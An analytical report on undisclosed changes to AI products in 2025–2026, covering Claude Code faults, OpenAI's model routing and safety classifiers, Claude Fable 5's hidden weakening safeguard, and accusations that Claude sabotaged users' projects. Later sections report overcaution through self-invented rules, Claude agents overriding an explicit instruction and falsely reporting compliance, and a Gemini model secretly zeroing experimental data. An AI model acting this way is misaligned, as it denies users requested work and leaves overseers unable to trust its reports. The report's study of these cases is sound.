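Anthropic claimed that the weights and the API had not got worse, and this held up. All three changes were in the software around the model, and API customers bypass that software. Willison accepted that the models were not to blame but concluded that the complaints were "grounded in real problems". The evidence comes mostly from Anthropic, but it is specific and nothing published contradicts it.

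Cherny's statement that Anthropic had disclosed the lower effort also held up. The changelog entry is dated March 4, and he discussed the setting on X two days later, saying high effort offered "more intelligence".

His denial, "This is false," was partly correct. Anthropic had not secretly lowered the effort, and neither the bug nor the word limit looks like an attempt to make Claude worse. But the bug came from a deliberate change to how Claude Code handled old thinking, and the changelog did not mention that change. One of the March 26 releases added a prompt encouraging users who returned after 75 minutes to clear their conversation, but readers could not have learned from this that the program would also delete Claude's thinking. In the sense used here, the deletion and the word limit were both silent changes.

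It is still unclear whether Shihipar's denial about demand was true. Anthropic was short of computing power. On March 26, the day the bug appeared, Shihipar announced that Free, Pro and Max users would use up their five-hour allowances faster on weekday mornings, Pacific time, "to manage growing demand". He expected about 7% of users to reach limits that they would not have reached before. Each of the three changes to Claude Code was meant to reduce the thinking, the stored text or the output. The Pragmatic Engineer's *The Pulse* argued in May that weakening Claude Code had conveniently lowered the load on Anthropic's machines.

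Anthropic's stated reasons overlap with that motive. It said that medium effort shortened waits and helped users get more from their allowances, but those allowances are tight partly because computing capacity is limited. One commenter quoted by InfoQ suspected that reducing latency was a "convenient excuse" for cutting the cost of idle sessions. Cherny said the reason was that someone resuming a 900,000-token conversation could use up a significant share of their allowance on a single message. Preventing this would benefit the user, but it would also save Anthropic money.

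Some of the evidence favors Anthropic. The deletion bug wasted computing power by making requests miss the cache. Anthropic also restored high effort during April, while it was still telling reporters that demand had stretched its infrastructure. If it had lowered effort only to save capacity, it would have had good reason to wait, although by then it was also under heavy pressure from customers.

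### Whether a changelog entry is enough

Even if the changelog mentioned the lower effort, many users felt that Anthropic had not told them about it. *Anthropic is facing a wave of user backlash* (Nolan, 2026) reports complaints that the company had failed to highlight the change. Pro subscribers using the desktop app or Cowork, Anthropic's tool for office work, could not have changed the default even if they had been notified.

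The changelog is a poor place to warn people because a single release can have dozens of entries, most about things like keyboard shortcuts and flickering screens. The March 4 entry described the medium setting as "the sweet spot between speed and thoroughness" and did not mention that Anthropic's tests had found a loss of intelligence. It also named only Opus 4.6 and subscribers on the Max and Team plans, whereas the postmortem lists Sonnet 4.6 as affected too. The dialog reached more people, but Anthropic later tried to make the setting clearer, which suggests that one dialog had not been enough.

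A commenter quoted by InfoQ said it felt deceptive for Anthropic to change the system prompt after publishing benchmark results obtained with an older one, and asked the company to at least tell users when it made such a change.

Others objected to how Anthropic had treated the people who complained. In *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code’s monthlong decline* (Nolan, 2026), Muratcan Koylan of Sully.ai says that the Claude Code team's replies made customers question the quality of their own work. Dave Kennedy, head of the security firm TrustedSec, welcomed the postmortem but called the month's wait "crummy". His team had measured a 47% drop in the quality of Claude's code, counting defects, security problems and unfinished tasks. That is far more than the 3% Anthropic found for the word limit, but the two figures measure different things.

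Anthropic rejected the accusation that it had not been transparent and told Nolan that it had documented the causes "in full". The postmortem is detailed, but customers needed the information while the faults were affecting their work.

The company also reset all subscribers' usage limits and promised that more of its staff would use the same version of Claude Code as customers. It said it would run a broad set of evaluations for each model whenever it changed the system prompt, and keep testing the effect of individual lines. It also promised to run longer trials of changes that might reduce intelligence and to release them gradually. Anthropic opened an account on X, ClaudeDevs, to explain product decisions and said it would post the same updates on GitHub, but it did not promise to announce every change to the prompt.

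These remedies did not prevent another unannounced change. In July 2026 Thariq Shihipar apologized for altering the tool Claude Code uses to ask users questions. People had told him the questions were unexpectedly holding up long jobs, and colleagues had liked his solution. He wrote that the change should have been opt-in "and on the Changelog".

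## Requests answered by a different model from the one selected

The 2026 faults in Claude Code changed what the selected model received, but that model still answered. A router can instead send the request to a different model. Between September 2025 and August 2026, OpenAI's users reported three sets of such switches. OpenAI mostly confirmed what it was doing after users had found it, so there are few denials to test. People mainly argued about whether OpenAI should have told users at the time.

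### How a router replaces a model

A router runs on the developer's servers, between the app and the models. ChatGPT's customers can pick a model, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI previews new safety features for ChatGPT* (2025). The developer can still program the router to override that choice in certain cases.

A router may send a message to a stricter or less capable model because of its text, for instance if a classifier takes it for a sign of distress or part of a cyberattack. The switch can also depend on the account, as when a subscriber has used up an allowance or when logins from several countries suggest that people are sharing a password. A developer may also assign customers at random to a test of a new version. Rewording a message can avoid a switch triggered by its text but not one triggered by the account, which can affect every conversation the user has.

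The app may still display the selected model's name when a different model answers. But ChatGPT's servers also send the browser a set of labels with each answer. Users can record these labels with the browser's developer tools. Subscribers who did this in the summer of 2026 posted the results in the OpenAI forum thread *5.6 pro model has been automatically downgraded*. The label "model_slug" matched the model they had selected, but "resolved_model_slug" named a smaller one. Codex users can find a similar "model" field in each response by turning on detailed logs.

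A mismatch between these labels is good evidence of a switch, because OpenAI's servers produce them. But users had to work out what "resolved_model_slug" meant from its name, and one asked OpenAI to explain it. Matching labels are weaker evidence that nothing has changed, since the developer decides what the labels contain.

Users have even less information when a company tests changes on some of them at random. In June 2024, users of Character.AI, a service on which people chat with invented characters, complained that their characters had become dull and forgetful. One user quoted in 404 Media's *No Bot is Themselves Anymore* dated the change to around June 22. After some weeks of the best performance she had seen, her characters got stuck in loops and seemed to remember only the last message or two. A company spokesperson replied, "We haven't made any major changes," but added that some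 users might have encountered a test environment that behaved a bit differently.

The characters would have changed without warning for anyone in such a test. The same article quotes an estimate of about 20 million monthly users, so a test on 1% of them would have reached 200,000 people, easily enough to produce many forum complaints even if nobody else noticed a change. The spokesperson did not say whether any test running that month could have caused the problems. Whether the denial was accurate is unresolved, and the word "major" would make it hard to refute even with the company's full records.

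### The safety router of September 2025

On September 2, 2025, OpenAI announced in *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* that it would soon send "some sensitive conversations" to a reasoning model such as GPT-5 Thinking, whichever model the person had selected. Its example was a conversation in which the system detected "signs of acute distress". OpenAI argued that its reasoning models followed safety guidelines more consistently and were harder to manipulate than its faster chat models.

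OpenAI had a particular reason to worry about GPT-4o, an older model that many users had become attached to. The Decoder reports that an update in the spring of 2025 made GPT-4o so flattering that it affirmed destructive emotions, including suicidal ones, and that OpenAI withdrew the update.

Users noticed that ChatGPT was passing some of their messages to a stricter model. Lex (2025), in *Analysis of a Previously Undisclosed Safety Router in OpenAI's GPT Models*, dates the discovery to September 27. The response data included the name of a model OpenAI had not announced, "gpt-5-chat-safety", and a label indicating that an "autoswitcher" had chosen it.

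Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, responded the next day in a statement that Willison (2025) reproduces. He acknowledged the "strong reactions to 4o responses" and confirmed that OpenAI had started testing a safety router. He wrote that OpenAI had "previously mentioned" that ChatGPT might switch models when a conversation touched on "sensitive and emotional topics". He said the switch would be temporary and would happen one message at a time.

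Critics accused OpenAI of replacing a narrow policy with a much broader one. The September 2 post was somewhat broader than they suggested, because it gave acute distress as just one example of a sensitive conversation. But it did not mention emotional topics in general, which would include happy ones such as the birth of a baby. The stricter model had also changed, from a reasoning model to either a reasoning model or a version of GPT-5 designed for such conversations. Turley's claim that OpenAI had already mentioned all this was therefore only partly right.

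Evidence from users suggests that the router reacted to ordinary warmth. Lex examined 48 exchanges with GPT-5 in which the user called ChatGPT "Nexus". The router sent "Distil that last reply for me" to the selected model, but it sent "That's amazing, Nexus. Distil it now for me" to the safety model, along with a question about how the views of "Nexus" differed from those of the language model.

Lex overstated the case in calling this proof that the router was policing people's relationships with ChatGPT. The two requests for a summary came from a long, affectionate conversation, and OpenAI's router considers context, so the earlier messages may have mattered as much as the wording. A better test would send each version many times in otherwise identical conversations. The examples do show that the safety model answered some messages that had no sign of distress.

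The Decoder reported that other users had confirmed similar results, and that a second hidden model, "gpt-5-a-t-mini", appeared to handle prompts that might be asking for something illegal. Turley's statement did not mention that model.

Turley also claimed that ChatGPT "will tell you which model is active when asked". The app could make this true by supplying the right name with each request, but the router chooses a model again for every message. Suppose the accountant in the earlier example tells Heron 3 that she has been crying over an audit, and a stricter model replies. She finds the reply oddly stiff and asks, "Which model are you?" That question is not emotional, so the router sends it to Heron 3, which correctly answers "Heron 3", but she wanted to know which model had written the stiff reply.

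A user would have to suspect a switch before thinking to ask about it. Nield noted in *OpenAI responds to furious ChatGPT subscribers* that users could not turn off the routing to other models and that it was not particularly clear when the switches happened. One subscriber complained of "silent overrides" and called the model menu "basically UI theater".

On October 3 OpenAI again changed which model received sensitive messages, this time announcing the change in its release notes. It wrote that it had improved GPT-5 Instant, its fast chat model, so that it handled these conversations as well as GPT-5 Thinking did. Sensitive messages would now go to GPT-5 Instant if the user had selected the automatic setting or a model without reasoning. OpenAI repeated that ChatGPT would tell users which model was active if they asked, but it announced no label for rerouted messages.

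### GPT-5.3-Codex and the cybersecurity checks

In February 2026 OpenAI used routing for a different purpose, to keep hackers from using its newest coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex. It was the first model the company treated as having "High" cybersecurity capability, meaning that it might remove real obstacles to large-scale attacks. The *GPT‑5.3‑Codex System Card* (February 5, 2026) reports that the model completed 12 of 15 simulated network attacks, compared with 8 for GPT-5.2-Codex.

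A fast classifier first checked whether each conversation had anything to do with cybersecurity. If it did, a slower reasoning model assessed how dangerous it was, taking into account the user's prompts, the tools Codex was calling and the output. OpenAI disclosed at launch that it would route "some high-risk traffic" to a less capable model and keep a record of warnings against each account.

A week later, a customer on the Pro plan noticed that Codex had become much slower during the afternoon and had a "very different feeling". The customer's post, *Ask HN* (2026), includes part of a Codex log from the evening of February 12. The customer had selected GPT-5.3-Codex, but the response's model field contained "gpt-5.2-2025-12-11". The customer later verified their identity with OpenAI, which was supposed to restore access, but then saw it happen again.

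OpenAI confirmed in *Cyber Safety*, a page for developers, that it was sending suspicious requests to GPT-5.2 and that the logs would show which model had responded. It also conceded that its checks might flag legitimate work, including work unrelated to security. Only the latest alpha version of the Codex command-line program, an early release for testers, displayed a notice when a request was rerouted. OpenAI promised notices in its other Codex products within days.

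OpenAI had therefore disclosed the policy before it could tell most customers when the policy applied to them. For customers without the notice, each switch was a silent change, and even those who had read the whole system card would not have known when GPT-5.2 was writing their code.

OpenAI's tests had given it good reason to expect mistakes. It ran the reasoning monitor on deliberately difficult examples, such as borderline requests and tricks that had fooled an earlier version:

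| Text checked | Share of risky examples caught | Share of flagged examples that were risky |
|---|---|---|
| Users' prompts | 77.8% | 37.1% |
| The model's responses | 88.8% | 24.1% |

Nearly two-thirds of the prompts flagged in this test were not risky enough to justify flagging. OpenAI wrote that it had accepted such errors to catch more of the dangerous requests.

These percentages do not apply to everyday use, where harmless requests are easier to recognize but dangerous ones are much rarer. If 100 out of 100,000 requests were dangerous, and the checks caught 80 of them but wrongly flagged 1% of the harmless ones, then 999 of the 1,079 flagged requests, or about 93%, would be harmless. OpenAI expected the checks to affect "a very small portion of traffic", which could be correct even if most of the people affected had done nothing wrong.

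At first OpenAI applied the checks mainly to whole accounts, so a mistake about one task could also downgrade a customer's other work. It planned to judge most requests individually later. *Codex CLI Cyber Safety* (Vaughan, 2026) lists complaints about mistaken flags that Codex users filed on GitHub between February and April. One user had been tidying up the interface of their own program, another was preparing an entry for a machine learning competition, and a third was working on a video downloader that used their own browser cookies. In the first case, OpenAI's staff came close to admitting that the flag was wrong when they thanked the user and said the report would help them tune the classifier.

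Even the notices OpenAI added could be vague. Vaughan quotes a banner telling users that their conversations had "multiple flags for possible cybersecurity risk" and that responses might take longer. A user who saw only that banner would not learn that a weaker model might be answering.

OpenAI planned to treat API customers differently. A participant in the forum thread *Introducing GPT-5.3-Codex* quoted the company's rules, under which an API customer who triggered the checks would temporarily lose access and get an error labeled "cyber_policy". Many people would find an error more annoying than a slower answer from GPT-5.2 because it stops their work, but they couldn't mistake it for an answer from GPT-5.3-Codex.

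### GPT-5.6 and the smaller model

OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol on July 9, 2026, and one Pro subscriber contacted support the next day because ChatGPT was not giving them the Pro version they had selected. Others who paid $100 or $200 a month soon posted response data in *5.6 pro model has been automatically downgraded*. The data listed "gpt-5-6-pro" as the requested model and "gpt-5-5-mini" as the resolved model. These subscribers said they had seen no notice of a usage limit or a fallback.

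By late August the complaints also covered GPT-5.6 with ordinary thinking, and some came from subscribers on the cheaper Plus plan. One of these subscribers, in *ChatGPT is silently downgrading to mini models*, found the same mismatch in the data and said that support knew nothing about it. In *Possible GPT-5.6 Sol routing mismatch*, another user reported that a request made with extended thinking selected had gone to GPT-5.5 mini on August 23, and gave the exact time. The user still saw the problem at about 1 p.m. Shanghai time on August 26, but it was gone by 5:30 p.m.

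The interface had become less informative. In an earlier thread about GPT-5.5 Pro, *Web & Mobile App*, a subscriber moved the mouse over the retry button and learned that GPT-5.3 mini had answered. According to *5.6 pro model has been automatically downgraded*, a user who did much the same in August saw "5.6 Sol used" on messages that they believed the mini model had written.

Asking ChatGPT which model it was sometimes worked better. On July 31 a subscriber who had selected Pro got a reply that identified the model as GPT-5.5 mini, which matched the response data. A Plus subscriber reported the same match in a thread called *Issue*. These two cases support Turley's claim from the previous year but don't settle it. They come from a different period, and in both the app seems to have sent every message to the same small model, so they don't test what happens when a router switches models for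 one message and then switches back.

Some of the other evidence was weaker. One subscriber submitted the same difficult prompt at five settings and had the answers ranked without labels. Pro came last, behind even Instant, the fastest setting. If all five answers had been equally good, Pro would have had a one-in-five chance of coming last. The subscriber acknowledged that a ranking could not identify which model had answered.

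The problem seems to have been related to individual accounts. A user who spent $500 in a month on Pro subscriptions had it on several accounts, but a friend's account worked normally on the same device for five days. Another user got worse answers for four days before ChatGPT showed a banner about "suspicious activity", which suggested that somebody else might be using the account. According to OpenAI's *Why am I receiving a ‘Suspicious Activity Alert?’*, logins from unexpected places and too many simultaneous sessions can trigger such warnings. Several of the people who complained used VPNs, which make a connection appear to come from somewhere else.

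The user with the banner then opened a new account from a new home connection. The banner was gone, but ChatGPT still answered a hard astrophysics question instantly and badly. The user posted no response data for the new account, so the fault there could have had another cause.

OpenAI first replied that it was looking into the problem. It later closed the main thread, writing that it had "worked on improving this behaviour" and that it might temporarily limit access to certain models "based on account activity", even for paying subscribers. It would not give details of the checks and warned that the limits would not stop completely. Subscribers had asked for much more:

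| Question | Evidence from users | OpenAI's public reply |
|---|---|---|
| Did GPT-5.5 mini answer? | Response data, and two replies that gave its name | Access to some models may be limited |
| What set off the switch? | Some users had VPNs, and one later saw a security banner | Account activity, with no details |
| Why did the screen still show GPT-5.6? | Menu and hover text | No explanation |
| Did these answers use up the Pro allowance? | One user hit a limit after Pro had worked only twice | No answer |
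| How many subscribers were affected? | Dozens of posts at most, so no basis for an estimate | No answer |

The reply confirmed a practice that OpenAI had already documented. A July 2026 version of OpenAI's *Troubleshooting Model Feature Access Issues* warned that suspicious activity "may prompt a temporary downgrade" and that users "may receive a notification". A support email that a user quoted in *Why does ChatGPT say suspicious activity detected?* described a downgrade as a precaution against apparent account sharing. OpenAI did not publicly confirm that such downgrades explained every case in the August threads. It had also repaired something, so a fault may have applied the checks too widely or hidden the notices.

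OpenAI makes a firmer promise on its help page for GPT-5.5 in ChatGPT, where it says that its protections against misuse may occasionally restrict an account and that "ChatGPT will notify you if this happens." If the downgrades were restrictions of this kind, the users' reports contradict that promise.

Some subscribers suspected that OpenAI was diverting computing power to new models. None produced evidence of that motive, and a general attempt to save capacity would not easily explain why one account worked and another failed on the same device. OpenAI's replies did not address the accusation, so there is no denial to judge.

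### Safety and the right to know

OpenAI has a reasonable argument for overruling the user's choice. A person in a crisis is unlikely to look for the model that handles crises best, and someone planning a cyberattack will not choose a weaker one. A safeguard that users could turn off would fail in many of the cases OpenAI built it for.

People who objected to the routing often asked for disclosure rather than a way to turn it off. Lex wanted OpenAI to publish the kinds of message that trigger the router, and argued that delivering a different product from the one selected might be deceptive under Australian consumer law. Subscribers in the August threads wanted the screen to show which model had answered. OpenAI could show this and still override their choice of model, much as Anthropic did when it made Claude Fable 5's switch to Claude Opus 4.8 visible.

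If OpenAI listed the exact signs of account sharing, people who share accounts would learn to avoid them. That could justify withholding details of the checks, as OpenAI did in August, but it doesn't explain why the screen should display the wrong model. A blunt warning might also make a distressed person feel rebuked for confiding in ChatGPT, though a small label with the model's name would carry less of that risk.

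Notices also help OpenAI find its own mistakes, because users can report a false alarm only if they notice it. OpenAI asked Codex users to report false alarms through the program's feedback command, but in February the users best placed to notice them were those who already knew how to read the logs. Others may have blamed their own prompts, or concluded that GPT-5.3-Codex was a bad model when GPT-5.2 had answered their requests.

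## Hidden weakening of Claude Fable 5 and later denials of sabotage

When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it deliberately made the model's answers to certain requests less useful, as a safeguard, without telling the user. OpenAI's safeguards, by contrast, gave some users a different model from the one they had selected. Anthropic abandoned its method within two days. In November, when developers accused newer Claude models of sabotaging their projects, screenshots of the old policy began to circulate again.

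### What the system card described

Anthropic described the safeguard in Fable 5's system card, published on June 9 (passage reproduced in Willison, 2026). The safeguard covered requests aimed at "frontier LLM development", meaning work on the most advanced language models. Anthropic's examples were pretraining software, systems that spread training across many machines, and the design of machine learning chips.

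Anthropic named three methods it might use to weaken the answers. Prompt modification changes the text that reaches the model. For example, if an engineer asked how to train a model on 10,000 chips, the system could add an instruction to keep the answer general. A steering vector is a list of numbers that the serving system adds to the model's internal calculations to push the model toward or away from a behavior. Parameter-efficient fine-tuning trains a small set of extra weights, which a developer can switch on for selected requests.

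All three methods can leave the original weights unchanged, so a denial that covered only the weights would have been true even if Anthropic had weakened an answer on purpose.

Fable 5 also had safeguards for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation (training one model on another's answers). When a request triggered one of these, a different model answered and the user could see the switch. Fable 5 itself still answered requests that triggered the safeguard for frontier development, which Anthropic wrote would "not be visible to the user". An engineer who triggered it could spend days following bad advice.

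In the passage that Mowshowitz quotes, Anthropic estimated that the hidden safeguard would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organizations. Those organizations might still have encountered it often. If they made up 0.1% of customers, sent an average number of requests each and accounted for all the affected traffic, the safeguard would have affected 30% of their requests. Companies that build AI probably send more requests than most customers, which would make the share lower.

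Anthropic disclosed its June policy of weakening some answers in the system card from the start, and concealed only which answers it had weakened. Some later reports give the impression that the whole measure was secret. Kowalski (2026), in *Anthropic Denies Claude Sabotages Work*, contrasts "a hidden limit in June" with a disclosed one in November. MadRobot's *Anthropic denies Claude secretly sabotages developers’ AI projects* (2026) says the company secretly limited some AI research.

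### Criticism and reversal

Anthropic's main reason for the safeguard was that recent models can speed up the development of their successors. It added that its terms of service already barred customers from using Claude to develop competing models, and that a technical safeguard would avoid helping those most willing to break this rule.

These are reasons to withhold help, but they don't explain why the user shouldn't be told. Secrecy does make safeguards harder to evade, because people who see a notice can reword their request until it gets through. But that is also true of requests about biology and cyberattacks, for which Anthropic had accepted visible safeguards.

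Pearl (2026), in *One AI Company’s ‘Overcaution’ Seems to Be Many Users’ ‘Sabotage’*, quotes a post in which Ethan Caballero called the reaction the angriest he had ever seen from AI researchers. Part of the anger was about the limit itself. *Thoughts on Claude Fable’s silent safeguards* objects that Anthropic was withholding its latest capabilities specifically from AI development, though it acknowledges that the stated target was narrower than all AI research. Critics also called the limit monopolistic because it held back people building or improving their own models.

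The secrecy also angered people. Nathan Lambert, a researcher, criticized the safeguard in Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* and treated it separately from the visible filters. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* quotes his view that a model that "gets less intelligent automatically without notifying me is categorically misaligned". Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, also reports criticism from Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI policy, and Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the research group fast.ai. Her headline quotes an accusation of "secret sabotage", which was made again in November.

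Other critics worried that the weakening could distort independent testing. A researcher measuring how well Fable 5 designs training systems might have mistaken its weakened answers for its real ability and published a score that understated the capability Anthropic considered dangerous.

Late on June 10 Anthropic gave in and said that requests for help with frontier development would now go to Claude Opus 4.8, a less capable model, and that users would see the switch. "We made the wrong tradeoff, and we apologize for not getting the balance right," the company said. In April it had also called lowering the reasoning effort in Claude Code "the wrong tradeoff."

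Anthropic warned that the visible version would cause more false alarms. It had to allow for people rewording their requests once they saw a notice, which is a plausible reason to flag a wider range of requests. Each false alarm would do less damage, though, because a researcher flagged by mistake would now get a labeled answer from Opus 4.8 instead of a secretly weakened one. Understanding AI judged that even after the change, Fable 5's filters were almost certainly stricter than those of any other leading model.

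Anthropic also revised the system card and recorded the replacement in its change log. It deleted a footnote about how the earlier safeguard affected the model's alignment, explaining that the safeguard was no longer different in kind from Fable 5's other safeguards. Later readers can therefore tell from the card that Anthropic started with a different policy.

### The promise never to degrade a model

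Anthropic wrote in its April 23 postmortem on Claude Code, "We never intentionally degrade our models." It released Fable 5 less than seven weeks later.

On a plain reading, the June safeguard broke this promise. Anthropic had designed it to make some answers worse, and the April sentence contains no exception for safety or for rare topics. *Behold Mythos!*, a summary of the release from the education company DeepLearning.AI, uses the same verb when it objects that Anthropic did not notify users when the model "had degraded its capabilities".

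Anthropic's denial can be read more narrowly, as a reply to the accusations it faced in April. Axios reported suspicions that the company had weakened Claude to control costs or to free computing power for Mythos, its larger model. On this reading, the denial meant only that Anthropic did not covertly make its models worse for those reasons. The June safeguard had a different purpose, and Anthropic published the policy. Fable 5 was also a new model, so nobody's existing model got worse.

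Anthropic may well have meant the narrow reading, but the wording is much broader. It had also used broad wording in September 2025, when it denied intentionally degrading quality because of demand "or other factors". Publishing the policy was better than hiding it, but the April sentence was not limited to *secret* degradation. Customers could reasonably take it to mean that Claude never gave a bad answer deliberately, which was false for some requests to Fable 5.

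The June safeguard does not show whether the sentence was true of Claude Code in April. But the word "never" made the sentence a statement of lasting policy, which the safeguard contradicted for about two days.

### The limits Anthropic set in training

Anthropic released Fable 5.2 on November 9 with a different kind of limit, which it announced in *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026). (Mythos 5.2 is the same underlying model with looser safeguards, for approved organizations.) During training, the company had held back some of the research skills that could most directly speed up AI development, including improving the design of language models and writing kernels, the small programs that carry out calculations on AI chips. Anthropic said Fable 5.2 was about as good as Opus 5.5 in these areas.

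*Proactivity Can Read as Sabotage* (Breunig, 2026) quotes the rest of the announcement. Anthropic wrote that the training changes had not affected related skills such as hardware development and traditional machine learning research, and that it did not alter those skills while serving the model. It also wrote that the model visibly falls back to Opus 5 on a few topics, including kernels for some unusual chips.

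Anthropic has therefore limited help with AI development in four ways since June:

| Measure | Who gets the weaker help | What answers | Notice with the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5's first safeguard | Users whose requests it flags | Fable 5, deliberately weakened | No |
| Fable 5's replacement safeguard | Users whose requests it flags | Opus 4.8 | Yes |
| Fable 5.2's training limits | Everyone | Fable 5.2, at about Opus 5.5's level in some skills | No, but announced at launch |
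| Fable 5.2's fallbacks | Users who ask about a few listed topics | Opus 5 | Yes |

Some outside evidence supports Anthropic's account of the training limits. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, tested an early version before release. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a statement that this version was stronger at AI research and development than the model Anthropic released. Breunig also points to an AI development benchmark on which Fable 5.2 does worse than GLM-5.3, an open Chinese model.

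People disagree about the motive. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic may have weakened the model to stay below a threshold in its safety policy for AI doubling the pace of its research. Pearl found that many Reddit users thought the company was trying to stop competitors. Breunig thinks it could be acting out of both caution and self-interest.

Anthropic announced the training limits at launch, and no customer had used a stronger Fable 5.2 that later got worse, so the limits were not a silent change. They still make complaints harder to interpret, because anyone who gets poor help with AI research can now point to Anthropic's admission that it wanted the model to be worse at some of it.

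### The accusations of November

On November 24, the AI developer Pietro Schirano wrote on X that Claude models would "try to sabotage the work at every stage" if people used them for machine learning research. He had written a set of instructions called DoNotSabotage that passed such work to OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra or Google's Gemini Neon. MadRobot reports that the post had nearly 3 million views.

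Edwin Wee Arbus, an Anthropic spokesperson, replied the next day that "we don't degrade answers about AI research at serving time". He mentioned the limits on kernel work in Fable 5.2, and the two men continued the exchange privately.

The accusations spread over Thanksgiving. Freedom Bunker's *Anthropic Insists Claude Isn’t Secretly Sabotaging Code As Dating App Posts Receipts* (2026) describes a comparison by Astropulse, a pixel artist who develops image models. A model built with Claude's help was still producing broken images after 24,000 training steps, while one built with Gemini Neon was producing clean images after 4,000. Astropulse said that Claude had ignored explicit instructions and built something different from what it had described. He later had Neon audit his other projects, and said that removing Claude's changes made his software generate images 1.6 times faster.

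Jake Kozloski, who runs the matchmaking company Keeper, made the most detailed accusation. He said Claude had secretly added rules to ignore his members' preferences about skin tone and had "intentionally sabotaged" a model that estimates IQ.

Arbus replied on November 27 that "Claude has not been trained to sabotage work." He acknowledged that Claude makes mistakes and that other AI agents might find them. He thought some of the reports looked like "overcaution", in which Claude follows rules it made for itself during a long task too rigidly. He advised users to ask Claude to review and remove such rules. In the same post, he admitted that Anthropic had kept limits on some AI research in Fable 5 hidden for two days in June, and called that a mistake.

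### Poor skills, overcaution and sabotage

Suppose an engineer asks Claude to write a program that trains an image model, and the finished model draws blurred pictures because the program shrank all the training images. If Claude is bad at this kind of programming, it would make the same mistake in anyone's project. If the computer ran out of memory on the first day and Claude made a rule to keep images small, still following the rule after the engineer bought a bigger machine would be overcaution. It would be sabotage if Claude had shrunk the images to spoil the result, especially if it then told the engineer it had used them at full size.

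The faulty line of code could be the same in all three cases, so she would need other evidence. If the session's log contains a rule about small images, and the blur disappears when she deletes the rule, overcaution is the likely cause. If Claude makes the same mistake whatever the program is for, poor skill is more likely.

To test for sabotage, she could run the task 100 times while describing it as a rival to Anthropic's products and 100 times while describing it as a classroom exercise. If the pictures came out blurred in 30 of the rival runs and 10 of the classroom runs, the gap would be about 3.7 standard errors. That is too large to attribute to chance, so it would show that the stated purpose affected the work. She would still need the logs to see whether Claude had misled her or had openly chosen a more cautious design for the commercial product.

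None of the accusers had published a test like this when Breunig wrote about the dispute on November 27. He had seen only screenshots and secondhand accounts, not complete logs or repeatable experiments. Astropulse's comparison suggests that Neon's version was better but doesn't show why, since an inefficient program could result from poor skill, overcaution or sabotage.

Breunig offers another explanation, based on his own experiments. An offhand remark could lead Claude to change several settings at once without telling him, so he had to find the changes and rerun the experiment. He had similar trouble with GPT and GLM models. Instructions to form a hypothesis and change one thing at a time largely solved the problem, which would be surprising if Claude had been sabotaging his research.

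When a model gives up, its failure may also look like sabotage. Kowalski reports that, according to Anthropic's system card, Mythos 5.2 quit without running an experiment in 63% of research tests. That is a serious weakness in a research assistant, but a user who checks can see that no experiment took place.

### Confessions and audits

Schirano wrote that Claude would admit "it was a mistake" when he confronted it. Breunig argues that such a confession proves nothing, because models almost always apologize to an angry user, even after making a good choice. He suggests pretending to be angry after a model has done excellent work and watching it back down. Asking a model for its reasons can still be useful, because the answer may point to a forgotten instruction from earlier in the session. The user can then look up that instruction, but can't check the model's account of its own motives that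 way.

AI models' confessions of sabotage are sometimes true. In *Covert Sabotage*, a study on Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro objected to an experiment and secretly replaced some of the experiment's data with zeros. It let the run appear successful and disclosed the change only when asked directly. The researchers had the transcript, so they didn't have to rely on the confession.

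The study also shows a gap in Arbus's denial. Models can sabotage research because they object to it, without any sign that their developer trained them to. The statement "Claude has not been trained to sabotage work" could therefore be true even if Claude had sometimes sabotaged work.

An accusation by another model is no better evidence than a confession if the question invites it. Kozloski told Neon to check whether Claude had sabotaged his code. Almost any large program contains odd decisions that an auditor could call suspicious, and Neon might have found "sabotage" in code by a careless human, or in its own. *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) included harmless models in its test of Anthropic's auditing methods for this reason. A human working with an automated auditor identified all three models trained to sabotage Anthropic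 and flagged neither of the two harmless ones. Kozloski could have run a similar test by mixing Claude's code with code from other sources and hiding who had written it.

### Keeper's logs

Kozloski later published better evidence than the audit, a timeline that one of his engineers had compiled from Claude's logs, the company's messages and the history of its code. According to Freedom Bunker, Keeper's head of machine learning told Claude on October 20 to keep every preference about looks unless it hurt accuracy, and Claude agreed. Within about an hour and a half, two of Claude's helper agents had set aside ethnicity and skin tone, and one of them had called ethnicity a "protected trait".

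Two days later Claude told an engineer that preferences about skin tone would stay. One of its agents recommended leaving the decision to a human, but another deleted the preferences anyway, and Claude reported that it had fixed "two real problems". On November 19 it drafted a message telling the head of machine learning that every preference was included. According to Keeper, about 6.5% of the members who had described the looks they wanted lost those preferences entirely. Someone who asked for light skin and blue eyes lost both preferences.

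If the timeline is accurate, Claude overrode an explicit instruction and gave Keeper's staff false information about it. Arbus's explanation of "overcaution" fits the override well, because the agents seem to have invented a rule and passed it on to one another, but it does not explain the false reports. The false reports may not have been deliberate, since several agents worked on the code and the one that wrote to the staff may not have known what another had deleted. But for Keeper, the result was much worse than an open refusal to use skin tone, which the company could have argued with or worked around.

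Other details suggest clumsiness. The same rule discarded preferences that mentioned freckles, which Keeper's model did not track but which are not a protected trait. Neon wrote the timeline summary and Keeper redacted the supporting exhibits, so outsiders cannot check what was left out.

The limits in Fable 5.2 cannot explain what happened, because the code lists Opus 5.5 as a co-author, Claude removed the preferences before Fable 5.2 came out, and a dating service has little to do with frontier AI development. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has tested earlier Claude models, including Opus 4.7, for a tendency to sabotage safety research, but such tests could not settle whether Opus 5.5 sabotaged a dating service.

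### How Anthropic's November denials stand

Arbus's first denial, that Anthropic does not degrade answers about AI research while serving them, was a little too broad, because the visible fallbacks to Opus 5 can do that for a few topics. The more important question, whether Anthropic still weakens any answers secretly, is unresolved. Nobody has published evidence that it does, and it has announced both its training limits and its fallbacks. But the June safeguard showed that the company was able and willing to weaken answers secretly.

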